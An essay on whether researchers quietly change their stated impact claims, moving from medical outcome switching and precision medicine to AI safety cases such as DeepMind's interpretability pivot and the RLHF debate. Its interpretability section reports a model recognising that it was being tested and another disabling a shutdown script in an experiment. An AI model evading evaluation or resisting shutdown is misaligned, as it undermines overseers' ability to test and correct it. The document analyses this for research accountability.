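The last reason is a good one for not penalising researchers whose forecasts fail, but a weaker one for not asking for forecasts at all. A forecast can include uncertainty, and Social Science Space argues that academics could make better predictions. Impact plans scattered through an application are also harder to find and compare with a final report than a two-page attachment. The councils had collected more than a decade of those attachments, which would have made a much larger sample than 101 abstracts.

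### Programmes that outlast their promises

In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?*, a 2016 opinion article in *JAMA*, Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis argue that whole fields can continue for decades after their promised benefits fail to appear. They mainly criticise the idea that genetics, stem cells and electronic health records will transform medicine. They estimate that about $15 billion of the $26 billion that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on outside research in 2016 went to projects that matched search terms such as "gene", "genome" and "stem cells". That must overstate spending on the idea, since many biologists mention genes without promising to transform medicine.

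*Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) revisits a 1999 article in which Francis Collins, who led the US part of the Human Genome Project, predicted how doctors would be using the genome in 2010. In 2000 he suggested that another 15 or 20 years might bring a "complete transformation" in treatment.

Joyner and colleagues compare the results with Collins's predictions. He expected a few genetic variants to explain most of the risk of common diseases, but hundreds or even tens of thousands seem to be involved in each. Few genes have an undisputed role in preventing disease or choosing drugs. In one randomized trial, matching drugs to the mutations in patients' tumours did not delay the progression of their cancer. Joyner and colleagues conclude that none of these big ideas has had a measurable effect on death rates, illness or life expectancy in the United States.

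They attribute the programmes' survival mostly to incentives. Grants, recognition and careers depend on the popular topics, and review panels penalise scientists who leave their speciality. People can also rename a programme, as they did when Collins's ideas became "personalized" and then "precision" medicine. Often nobody has agreed when a programme would count as having failed. By April 2016, the US government had paid $34 billion to encourage electronic records, but nobody had set clear targets for better health or lower costs. Joyner and Paneth (2019) add in a newspaper piece, *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, that colleagues privately tell them they agree but fear losing their grants. These colleagues chose to write to two well-known critics, so we can't tell how common their view is.

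Joyner and colleagues think basic researchers should not be asked to promise benefits, because nobody can honestly do so. When a project does promise specific benefits, they want assessors with no stake in the field to check regularly whether the benefits have arrived, at what cost and for how many people. In effect, these checks would give large programmes a primary outcome. Publications, prizes and citations would not count. Programmes that fail would close, and scientists who admit that their line of research isn't working would get help to switch to another.

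The Personalized Medicine Coalition's *Understanding the Case for Personalized Medicine* answers a later critic, the philosopher James Tabery, by pointing out that his argument draws on his father's cancer treatment more than a decade earlier. One old case is weak evidence, but this reply doesn't apply to Joyner and colleagues, who relied on trials and national statistics. Other defenders say that precision medicine should include much more than genes, such as how a patient's illness develops over time. That might well lead to better care, but it is a different aim from the one Collins described, and achieving it would not make his predictions correct.

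A better reply is that the critics looked too early. They wrote in 2016 that sickle cell disease still had no targeted treatment sixty years after its genetic cause was found. The FDA approved two gene therapies for it in December 2023. With a median lag of 24 years, a programme that began around 2000 would have produced fewer than half of its eventual successes by 2016. Life expectancy is also a very demanding test, because a drug can save thousands of people with a rare disease without changing the national average.

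This reply is a better defence of the research than of the forecast. Collins named 2010, so a benefit that arrives in 2023 doesn't make the forecast accurate. Whether the money was well spent depends on what else it could have bought.

### Benefits nobody predicted

Many defenders of basic research would say that it shouldn't be judged by its promised applications, because the most valuable results are often unplanned. For example, Pfizer developed sildenafil for angina, a kind of chest pain, and the results were disappointing. But men in the early trials reported erections, and in 1998 the FDA approved the drug as Viagra.

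The follow-up of 101 promises included only papers that made a promise, so it would miss benefits from research that made none. Lovell-Badge points out that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA did not mention medicine. Lovell-Badge also notes that Crowley had found papers on cloning growth hormone and other proteins that led to successful treatments but were missed by the follow-up's search. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, who did the follow-up, wrote that basic research often leads to breakthroughs by answering fundamental questions.

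It is much harder to establish how often this happens. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that about 40% of the articles they judged essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim at the time. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a critical article on animal experiments, reports a later reassessment by Grant and colleagues, who put the share of basic research between 2% and 21%, depending on the method, and called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". The estimates depend on which articles count as essential and which count as basic, so neither deserves much confidence.

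Even a reliable 40% would not show that undirected research is a good bet. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 articles, of which 800 are basic and 200 clinical, and 100 turn out to be essential to some advance. If 40 of those are basic, then 5% of basic articles and 30% of clinical ones proved essential. Starting from the successes hides the 760 basic articles that led nowhere. (They may have been valuable in other ways, of course.)

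The same problem arises when a single project fails at its aim and produces something else. Pfizer tested sildenafil as an angina drug, and it turned out to treat erectile dysfunction. That benefit is real, but it is evidence of a good original plan only if a good plan would have been more likely than a bad one to produce it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder thinks a project's theory of impact has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound theory delivers its promised benefit 30% of the time, and an unsound one does so 3% of the time, by luck. Unforeseen benefits are common in both cases because so many things could count. A project with 20 possible side benefits, each with an independent 5% chance, has a 64% chance of producing at least one, by the same arithmetic as a trial with 20 outcomes.

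| What happened | Chance if the theory was sound | Chance if it was unsound | Chance that it was sound, given the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promised benefit arrived | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Some unforeseen benefit arrived | 70% | 60% | 54% |

The last column divides the first percentage by the sum of the first two, which works because the funder started at even odds. The promised benefit should make the funder much more confident in whoever chose the project, while the unforeseen benefit should barely affect that confidence. Nearly any year of research will train somebody, for example, so the training of two junior researchers in the hypothetical lie-detector project is weak evidence that the detector was worth trying.

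An unforeseen benefit can be good evidence for a different judgment, such as a funder's belief that curious people working on deep questions will produce useful things that nobody can name in advance. If the funder writes this belief down beforehand, citing such benefits later isn't rationalizing. The funder can also test the belief by comparing its projects with a similar group chosen another way, as long as it counts every project, including the ones that led nowhere.

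A team can also turn a lucky result into a prediction and test it. Pfizer saw sildenafil's effect on erections as a side effect in a disappointing angina trial. Before asking the FDA to approve the drug for erectile dysfunction, it ran new randomized trials that had erectile function as the outcome and that the drug could have failed.

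## Two changes of stated impact in AI safety research

AI safety researchers can rarely test a claimed benefit as Pfizer did, because the benefit is often that a disaster doesn't happen. Outsiders can still ask what a team said its work was for, when it said so, and whether it admitted changing its mind.

A team at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was giving up its original aim. At OpenAI, safety researchers helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT, and they and their critics have since argued about whether this work made AI safer. We have some documents on both cases, but much of the evidence is people's recollections.

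### What auditors of AI research have measured

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They examined how far the models in each paper were behind the best available, and whether the abstract drew conclusions about those models or about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor collected 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model. Where they could, they looked up each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compared its score with that of the best public model at the time of the experiment.

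The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A team that tests one cheap model with reasoning turned off, then writes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", has claimed more than it found, even if it reported every planned outcome.

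The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the experiment, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The gap may be smaller in these papers because authors who report dates also choose better models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were.

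Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit and disclosed several changes. For example, they switched to a cheaper language model for coding the papers, and they repeated the search after finding that a row limit had cut off 35,363 records. They also report that one of their three confirmatory hypotheses failed. But they say they registered the audit before the preprint, which doesn't by itself establish that they registered it before seeing any data.

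The audit covers what models can do, not claims about impact, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not accuse the researchers who tested the models of bad faith. They consider the method in *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, closest to their own. *Safetywashing* compares claims about safety with the evidence behind them. Neither audit compares what a project was supposed to achieve with what its researchers later said it had achieved, or measures how often AI safety researchers preregister their work, so we have no rate for this field to set beside COMPare's.

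### DeepMind's interpretability team

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. DeepMind's team had been pursuing the most ambitious version of this, which was to reverse engineer a neural network completely. This was a direct route to safety, because researchers who could read everything a model was computing might be able to tell whether it was deceiving them.

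The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a particular city or a flattering tone.

At first the team judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful a better score was. Perfect accuracy would have been very useful but was unrealistic, and the team could not say how much error a safety researcher could tolerate.

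The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better than one built from the model's raw activity, because the features were easier to interpret, but the detector mostly did no better. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. In 2025 the team reported these negative results and cut back its work on autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For instance, they had helped to show that models internally represent which people and places they can recall facts about.

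Late that year the team announced a broader shift to what it called "pragmatic interpretability". It would start most projects from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, choose a test on current models that stands in for it, and use whatever method works, however simple.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing tests, and it had also become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signal for this recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This repaired the safety test, although the researchers did not understand most of what the model was doing.

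Another example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt to survive. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its internal activity, and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team concedes that work like this goes beyond mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense.

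### A declared change made after the results

DeepMind's team did well by the standards COMPare applied to trials. It named the old aim and the new one, gave its reasons, and admitted to significant tactical errors. It didn't claim that the autoencoder work had succeeded. One longtime critic of interpretability considered the outcome foreseeable. He still thanked the team for writing it down, because in his experience most people change direction quietly.

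But DeepMind's team changed its aim because of its results, whereas the remdesivir investigators changed their primary outcome before seeing any. Changing an outcome because of the results would be a serious weakness in a trial. It matters less here because the team has in effect begun a new study, in which the new aim applies to new projects that can each still fail.

The same difficulty arises when researchers judge old work by the new aim. The team now thinks its study of how models represent familiar people and places mattered more as evidence that autoencoders can make discoveries than for what it showed about why models invent facts. That may be true, but to find out whether they expected it, we would have to compare this judgement with what they wrote when they began the study.

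The same goes for the team's account of why it worked on autoencoders. The announcement was written in late 2025, so it is a record of what the team intended then but only a recollection of what it hoped for in 2024. Papers from 2024 are better evidence of those hopes, though even they would have been written at the end of each project.

The new rules also allow something like HARKing. A researcher on an exploratory project may follow her curiosity for a limited period, often about two weeks, and after making a discovery, look for a task on which it proves useful. If she tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked, she has the same problem as the migraine team with its ten outcomes. She could address it by reporting all ten results, or by naming an eleventh task in advance and testing her discovery on that.

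We can't tell from the change alone what motivated it. The team cites disappointing results and new opportunities from rapid progress in AI. It partly framed the question as how people with its skills could do the most good. Any group would prefer an answer that didn't involve disbanding, but the question is also a sensible one for people with those skills.

### Whether a breakthrough can have a theory of impact

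Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind the change. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would alter the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo thinks that asking researchers for plans that produce results within ten years steers them away from such discoveries.

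Newton and Darwin are a poor sample for the same reason as the unplanned drug discoveries, but they show that a good scientist may have no theory of impact to write down.

DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection. It accepted that undirected research might produce the largest insights and that part of the field should pursue it, but thought researchers already chose such work too often because they enjoy it. One commenter replied to Ngo that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. Another pointed out to him that curiosity had also driven the AI research that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that AI had advanced by no longer trying to understand intelligence, though he admitted that such explanations are easy to come up with in hindsight.

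Even if Ngo is right, a researcher can leave an honest record by writing that she wants to understand how networks store knowledge and can't yet name a use for the answer.

### The charge against human-feedback work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work. The company used RLHF in ChatGPT, which drew enormous investment into AI after its release in November 2022. For anyone who thinks that faster progress makes AI more dangerous, this investment was a serious harm.

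Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, accuses safety researchers at the leading companies of speeding up AI in the name of safety. He argues that they could easily rationalize the work because there are so many ways the future might go, and the past might have gone without them. A researcher who wants prestige, or to matter, can focus on the possibilities in which her work helps. Ngo includes himself, writing that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

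In this dispute, someone who makes chatbots more capable can argue that safety researchers need capable models to study, that progress now will prevent a more sudden jump later, or that somebody else would have built the same thing anyway. Each would be a good reason under some circumstances. But nobody has data on what would have happened without the work, whereas a trial team that picks one of ten outcomes at least has data on the other nine.

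Ngo gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI project led by John Schulman to let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as safety research on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and says this persuaded several safety-minded colleagues to join. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

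If Ngo's memory is accurate, the team had a theory of impact and the project also contributed to a hugely successful product. That doesn't show that anyone changed the theory to excuse the product, or that the theory was insincere, since a model that checks its sources might well be more honest. Ngo doesn't clearly recall whether or how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in safety terms. He guesses that they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

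### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. About two months after ChatGPT appeared, he published a defence of that work, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He says he has held the views behind it since 2015 and never expected simple RLHF to be enough.

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people judge a model's actions by their expected consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He also expected problems, because people can't always judge consequences, and a deceptive model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He was interested in more advanced methods, such as having AI systems help people judge consequences. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought any training that relied on expensive human judgements was impractical. He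 worked on RLHF to show that it was feasible and to get people working on its flaws.

On this account, RLHF helped safety mainly indirectly. Christiano argues that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by speculating, and that several more ambitious proposals need the same machinery. He adds that safety researchers who avoid anything useful to industry will have little practice at making their ideas work.

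He then answered the charge that RLHF sped up AI. He thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding RLHF back would create an "overhang", in which people underestimate what AI can do and progress is more abrupt once they find out.

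In one of his answers, Christiano specifies what would count against his defense of RLHF. He writes that if critics are right that this whole approach to safety can't work, that would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would not be real. He doesn't believe the approach is hopeless.

### How much ChatGPT owed to human feedback

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought people were mostly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to progress they hadn't noticed before. He expected a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

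Two versions of GPT-3 allow a rough comparison. According to commenters citing OpenAI's documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano considered the improvement modest. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how people would have received a chatbot made without any human feedback.

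In 2026 Ngo cited further evidence from OpenAI, which had reported that its human raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model over 100 times as large. Ngo understood the larger model to have learned by imitation. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, cautioned that the smaller model was trained on the preferences of similar raters, so it may have learned to give answers that they in particular like. Ngo thinks this is plausible but says it doesn't change his point much.

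Ngo also cites Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. Habryka used the same example in the 2023 discussion, but said it rested on an outside writer's guesses about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Ngo states the claim as fact. He may know more, since he worked at OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, but he doesn't say how he knows.

Habryka and Christiano first disagreed about whether the $10 billion figure was absurd, but came closer together once they defined their terms. Habryka estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that the extra $10 billion would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the delay would have been one to four weeks. Habryka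 thought the money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it was aimed directly at building such systems. Their estimates still differed by a few weeks, and neither could measure the actual effect.

### Counting benefits and harms the same way

Christiano argued that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT with RLHF, or with something equally good, whatever the safety researchers did. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. He also recalled people defending RLHF research to him by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them.

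If others would have developed RLHF a year later, then the safety researchers brought forward both its benefits and its harms by a year. They can't consistently claim credit for the benefits while treating the harms as inevitable. One commenter on Ngo's essay calls this "accounting fraud."

Responding to a similar objection, Christiano argued that most research has an effect by making things happen sooner and in a different way, and that critics have to weigh the harms against the benefits. This is coherent as long as he assumes the same delay for both. In a footnote he marks as added much later, he makes a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He gives no similar figure for the benefits, so readers can't weigh the two as he recommends.

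Christiano hoped that RLHF would lead to progress on more advanced methods, and wrote in 2023 that it had already had a real impact in helping people work on harder problems. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came", and says he knows of only two attempts at more principled work at OpenAI, neither of which went far. The obvious way to settle the disagreement would be to list the projects that RLHF made possible, but neither man does so.

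Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic working on these more advanced methods, found most of Christiano's arguments solid. He agreed that RLHF was the right first step, since researchers need a simple method to compare complicated ones with. But he considered the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect, and Ngo agrees. Marks asked for a more careful estimate of what safety research had achieved. Ngo replied that this would require judging what would have happened without that research, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably.

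That answer also limits Ngo's own case, and he accepts that he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He claims that the researchers reasoned in a way that made self-deception easy. He wants people to presume rationalization whenever someone relies on a hypothetical that is very hard to check, unless that person has demonstrated integrity. Another commenter objected that this would rule out too much good work, and preferred a community in which people honestly try to compare possible futures, even if they sometimes fool themselves. Ngo's rule also has no obvious way to clear someone whose hard-to-check argument is correct.

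### Documents and memories

Much of the evidence about what people intended comes from participants looking back.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Christiano began RLHF work as a step towards more advanced methods | His own account in 2023, which refers to a post from 2015 |
| Schulman presented WebGPT as a way to make models more honest | Ngo's memory, about five years later |
| ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code | Ngo's understanding from colleagues |
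| Christiano had expected RLHF to have a smaller commercial effect than it did | Habryka's memory of conversations, some of them online |
| Raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger one | OpenAI's published results |

Some of these memories could be checked. Habryka said he might be misremembering and suggested going back through the old comments. Christiano's 2015 post should show whether he already regarded RLHF as a first step. For WebGPT, the best evidence would be a proposal written before the work began.

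Ngo does find one mismatch between theory and practice. Christiano's theoretical writing emphasized the safety of training AI to imitate people, yet the papers from OpenAI added RLHF to improve performance. Ngo argues more broadly that safety researchers at all the leading companies said language models were a safer path than reinforcement learning, then applied reinforcement learning to language models. He takes this as significant evidence that they were insincere. But someone could sincerely believe that a language model with some reinforcement learning is safer than a system built by reinforcement learning from the start. Christiano wrote in 2023 that, for equally useful models, RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation, though he was uncertain.

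A dated statement of purpose doesn't prove sincerity either. Anthropic's first paper aimed to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and presented this as direct work on the safety problem. Ngo finds that absurd because the assistant was a forerunner of the company's main product, but he says he doesn't know which authors believed it and which were rationalizing.

An old public comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic AI safety researchers, shifted Ngo's view of the RLHF work at OpenAI. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had liked the research. Another corrected this, saying that he had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, because the team had realised that its method would break down if pushed too hard and had measured how far it could go. Ngo called this surprising and said that it moved him a little away from thinking the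 work had gone wrong in a predictable way, and towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

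## What the cases predict about impact claims in AI safety

Nobody has audited impact claims in AI safety, so any forecast about them has to come from related cases. The closest case anyone has measured is that of AI companies' safety frameworks, in which the companies promise how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to any they find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed.

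Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In the eight revisions where companies gave some account of what changed, they made 392 changes that affected what they had promised. The accounts did not mention 118 of these changes (30%) and covered another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming a type of commitment without explaining how it had changed. If vague mentions don't count as disclosure, the undisclosed share is 64%.

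Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress running at twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" the thresholds.

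Language models helped with the first coding and did all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a mention was clear or vague, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu infers nothing about motives. A framework is also a promise about a company's conduct, which is easier to define precisely than a claim that research will do some good.

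| Case | Fixed beforehand | Who could check | Direction of changes | Declared? | What reduced the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | Outcomes in a company protocol | The company, then outsiders after lawsuits | Towards the drug | No | A reanalysis using the original outcomes |
| Other medical trials | Outcomes in a registry or protocol | Anyone with a few hours to spare | Mostly towards significance, where auditors could tell | Seldom | Possibly registration |
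| Social science papers | Questionnaires, dissertation hypotheses or preregistrations | Anyone who found the record | Towards significance, but unclear in preregistered psychology | Often not | Possibly registered reports |
| Promised medical treatments | A type of treatment, usually with no deadline | Anyone, decades later | Not measured | Not measured | Nobody tested a remedy |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Written commitments | Anyone who compared versions | Mostly towards weaker commitments | About a third clearly | Marked-up copies showing every edit |
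| DeepMind's interpretability team | A general aim | Readers of its papers | Towards practical tests | Yes | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's human-feedback work | General reasons, some in old posts | Mostly the participants, from memory | Disputed | Disputed | Nobody tested a remedy |

Public records alone have not made people declare their changes, but making versions easier to compare seems to help. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of some revisions. In the one Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, but two of them were not clearly identified in the company's written summaries.

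The only full "yes" in the disclosure column belongs to an AI safety team. This is weak evidence that the field is unusually open, because we wouldn't find an announcement from a team that changed its aim quietly.

### The argument from precedent

Someone who expects AI safety researchers to behave like the researchers in the other cases is relying on four premises:

1. People who can choose their outcomes after seeing the results tend to choose flattering ones.
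2. AI safety researchers have at least as much freedom in choosing an impact claim as trial investigators have in choosing an outcome.
3. Their incentives to choose a flattering claim are comparable.
4. No stronger check stops them.

If all four are true, we should expect researchers to shift their impact claims towards whatever makes the finished work look worthwhile. This is an argument by analogy, so it can't show that any particular team has done this.

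Most of the cases support the premise about flattering choices. The interrupted time series and the preregistered psychology papers are exceptions, but the researchers in both cases had published a plan, so they may have been more careful than most or may have expected somebody to check.

The claim about freedom looks the safest of the four. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* lists 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability research could reduce the risk of catastrophe. He wrote it at least two years before his team at DeepMind announced its change of aim. He points out that some of the arguments overlap, but a researcher can also choose when the benefit should arrive and what to assume would have happened without her work.

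Researchers also have a lot of freedom over their results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher could try hundreds of combinations and report only the one they liked.

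*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) similarly found that, in its tests of model safety, using a simple keyword search instead of a language model to identify refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings. The paper calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" but doesn't give a count.

A team may sensibly prefer work that could help in several ways, in case one of them depends on a mistaken assumption, so having many possible routes to impact doesn't mean that researchers abuse them. But people sometimes choose the work first and find a reason for it afterward. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop exercise meant to help researchers think through what they were aiming for and why. Many of them were already excited about studying the insides of models. Such an exercise is useful at the start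 of a project, but at the end it would produce rationalizations for work already done.

### Incentives and critics

The incentives are harder to compare. Most safety researchers don't have a drug company's financial stake in their results, but neither did the doctoral students whose articles left out failed hypotheses. Safety researchers at AI companies may be closer to GSK's position, since their work can also improve a product.

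A commenter on Ngo's essay *What just happened?* says that in early 2023 his research group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, and chose not to write about those ideas. He says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and raising money as a result.

Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but he would rather not die. Few researchers in other fields have such a personal stake in whether their work succeeds, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason to be honest with herself. But most trial investigators presumably want their patients to recover, and outcome switching is still common among them. The first commenter thought that people seldom knowingly trade safety for money, and that their beliefs instead shift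 until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful.

AI safety has fewer formal checks than medicine and a livelier culture of criticism. It has no registry for impact claims, but critics don't need an editor's permission to publish a reply. For example, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the DeepMind team's new approach. It argues that interpretability methods will have to compete with simpler ones on practical tests, and that the work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it produced no understanding.

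Critics like this one mostly argue about whether an agenda is promising. They would need to know a team's earlier reasons to notice that it had quietly changed them. Some people also hold back. Ngo reread an old post about the community's relationship with AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it, he thinks out of fear of alienating OpenAI.

The argument is strongest on researchers' freedom and weakest on their incentives. It gives us reason to expect some impact rationalization, but not to assume it is as common as outcome switching in medicine.

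### Why a medical rate won't transfer

A trial ends on a known date with a result that the investigator has to report, hide or explain away. The benefit of AI safety research may be decades off or impossible to observe directly, so a researcher can keep her original claim for years, as the promoters of precision medicine did, and has less reason to switch to a different one. The long wait also makes it harder to show that she was wrong.

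Because AI safety research has no significance threshold, a researcher gains less from a small change of outcome than a trial investigator does, but she also never has to call a result a failure. We should probably expect fewer clear outcome switches than in medicine and more claims that are too vague to audit.

About a third of medical trials have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. We can't apply that figure to AI safety, because the switching rate depends on how often projects disappoint as well as on how researchers respond. Suppose researchers switch outcomes only after a disappointing result, and half of them do. If 62% of trials disappoint, 31% will contain a switch. If only 20% of safety projects have visibly disappointed by the final report, 10% will contain a switch, even though researchers in both fields are equally prone to switching.

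The counting rules also affect the result. Zhu's 64% falls to 49% if we count whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and to 20% if we also accept vague mentions as disclosure. An auditor of impact claims would face the same choices, and nobody has yet agreed on what counts as one claim.

### What eight possible routes do to a success story

Being able to choose among many routes to impact weakens the evidence even if everyone is honest. Suppose a funder thinks an interpretability agenda has a 20% chance of producing a real benefit. If the benefit exists, it comes through one route, such as catching deceptive models, and observers recognise it 90% of the time. Each route without a real benefit has a 10% chance of looking successful by luck, perhaps because a company adopted a similar tool for unrelated reasons.

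First, suppose the team names the right route in its application and that route later looks successful. Out of 1,000 agendas like this one, 200 have a real benefit, and 180 of those look successful. The other 800 have no benefit, but 80 of them look successful by luck. So 180 of the 260 agendas that look successful have a real benefit, and the funder should raise its estimate from 20% to about 69%.

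Now suppose the team names no route in advance and afterwards looks for success along any of eight, each with an independent 10% chance of a lucky success. If the agenda has no benefit, the chance that all eight look unsuccessful is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The chance of at least one lucky success is therefore about 57%, so about 456 of the 800 agendas without a benefit would have one.

An agenda with a real benefit will almost always look successful. It looks unsuccessful only if observers miss the benefit (10%) and the other seven routes all look unsuccessful too (0.9^7, or 48%), which happens about 5% of the time. So about 190 of the 200 agendas with a real benefit look successful. Adding the 456 that look successful by luck gives 646 apparent successes, of which only about 29% have a real benefit.

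The next table changes the number of routes and keeps the other assumptions.

| Routes the team can choose from | Chance of a success story if there is no benefit | Chance of a success story if there is a benefit | Chance that the benefit is real, given a success story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (named beforehand) | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 92% | 46% |
| 8 | 57% | 95% | 29% |
| 19 | 86% | 98% | 22% |

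When a team can claim success by any of the 19 routes on Nanda's list, a funder learns almost nothing from a success story. The routes overlap in practice, so they probably give the team fewer than 19 independent chances to claim success.

The 69% also assumes that the team names the right route. A team that picks one of the eight at random will usually miss the real benefit, and success on the named route then raises the estimate only to about 33%. Ngo's objection about breakthroughs applies here, because a scientist who can't foresee the use of her work gains little by guessing.

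Naming an easy route to impact doesn't help much either. Suppose a team promises to train two junior researchers, and the training would look successful 60% of the time even if the team's agenda were worthless. Success then raises the estimate only to 27%.

### Four predictions

If AI safety resembles the other cases, most undeclared changes to impact claims should make a project look better than its original claim would have. Some new claims would look better by chance, so an auditor should compare them with claims picked at random from the routes to impact the team could have named, rather than just check whether more than half of the changes are flattering. If the new claims were no more flattering than the random ones, this prediction would be wrong.

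The cases also suggest that most final reports won't mention the change. This prediction would be wrong if most teams that changed their claim named the old one and explained why they dropped it. Some researchers already do this. After registering his study, Gringras realised that one set of questions didn't test a safety property. He added a suitable set in a disclosed addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison. The DeepMind team also published its reasons, and Nanda (2025) explained them the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

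The cases predict that after a null result, teams will tend to switch from direct routes to impact to indirect ones, where success is easier to claim. Teams with good results may also list indirect benefits, so an auditor has to compare how often each group switches. If teams with null results switched no more often than the others, that would count against the prediction.

DeepMind's team is a counterexample because it moved towards more direct work after disappointing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's announcement, says that the theory of change behind a focused project usually stays the same, even if the team adjusts its nearer-term goal. An auditor could check this claim against the team's projects. Other teams may respond differently to similar evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, treats Anthropic as an exception to the wider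 move away from ambitious interpretability.

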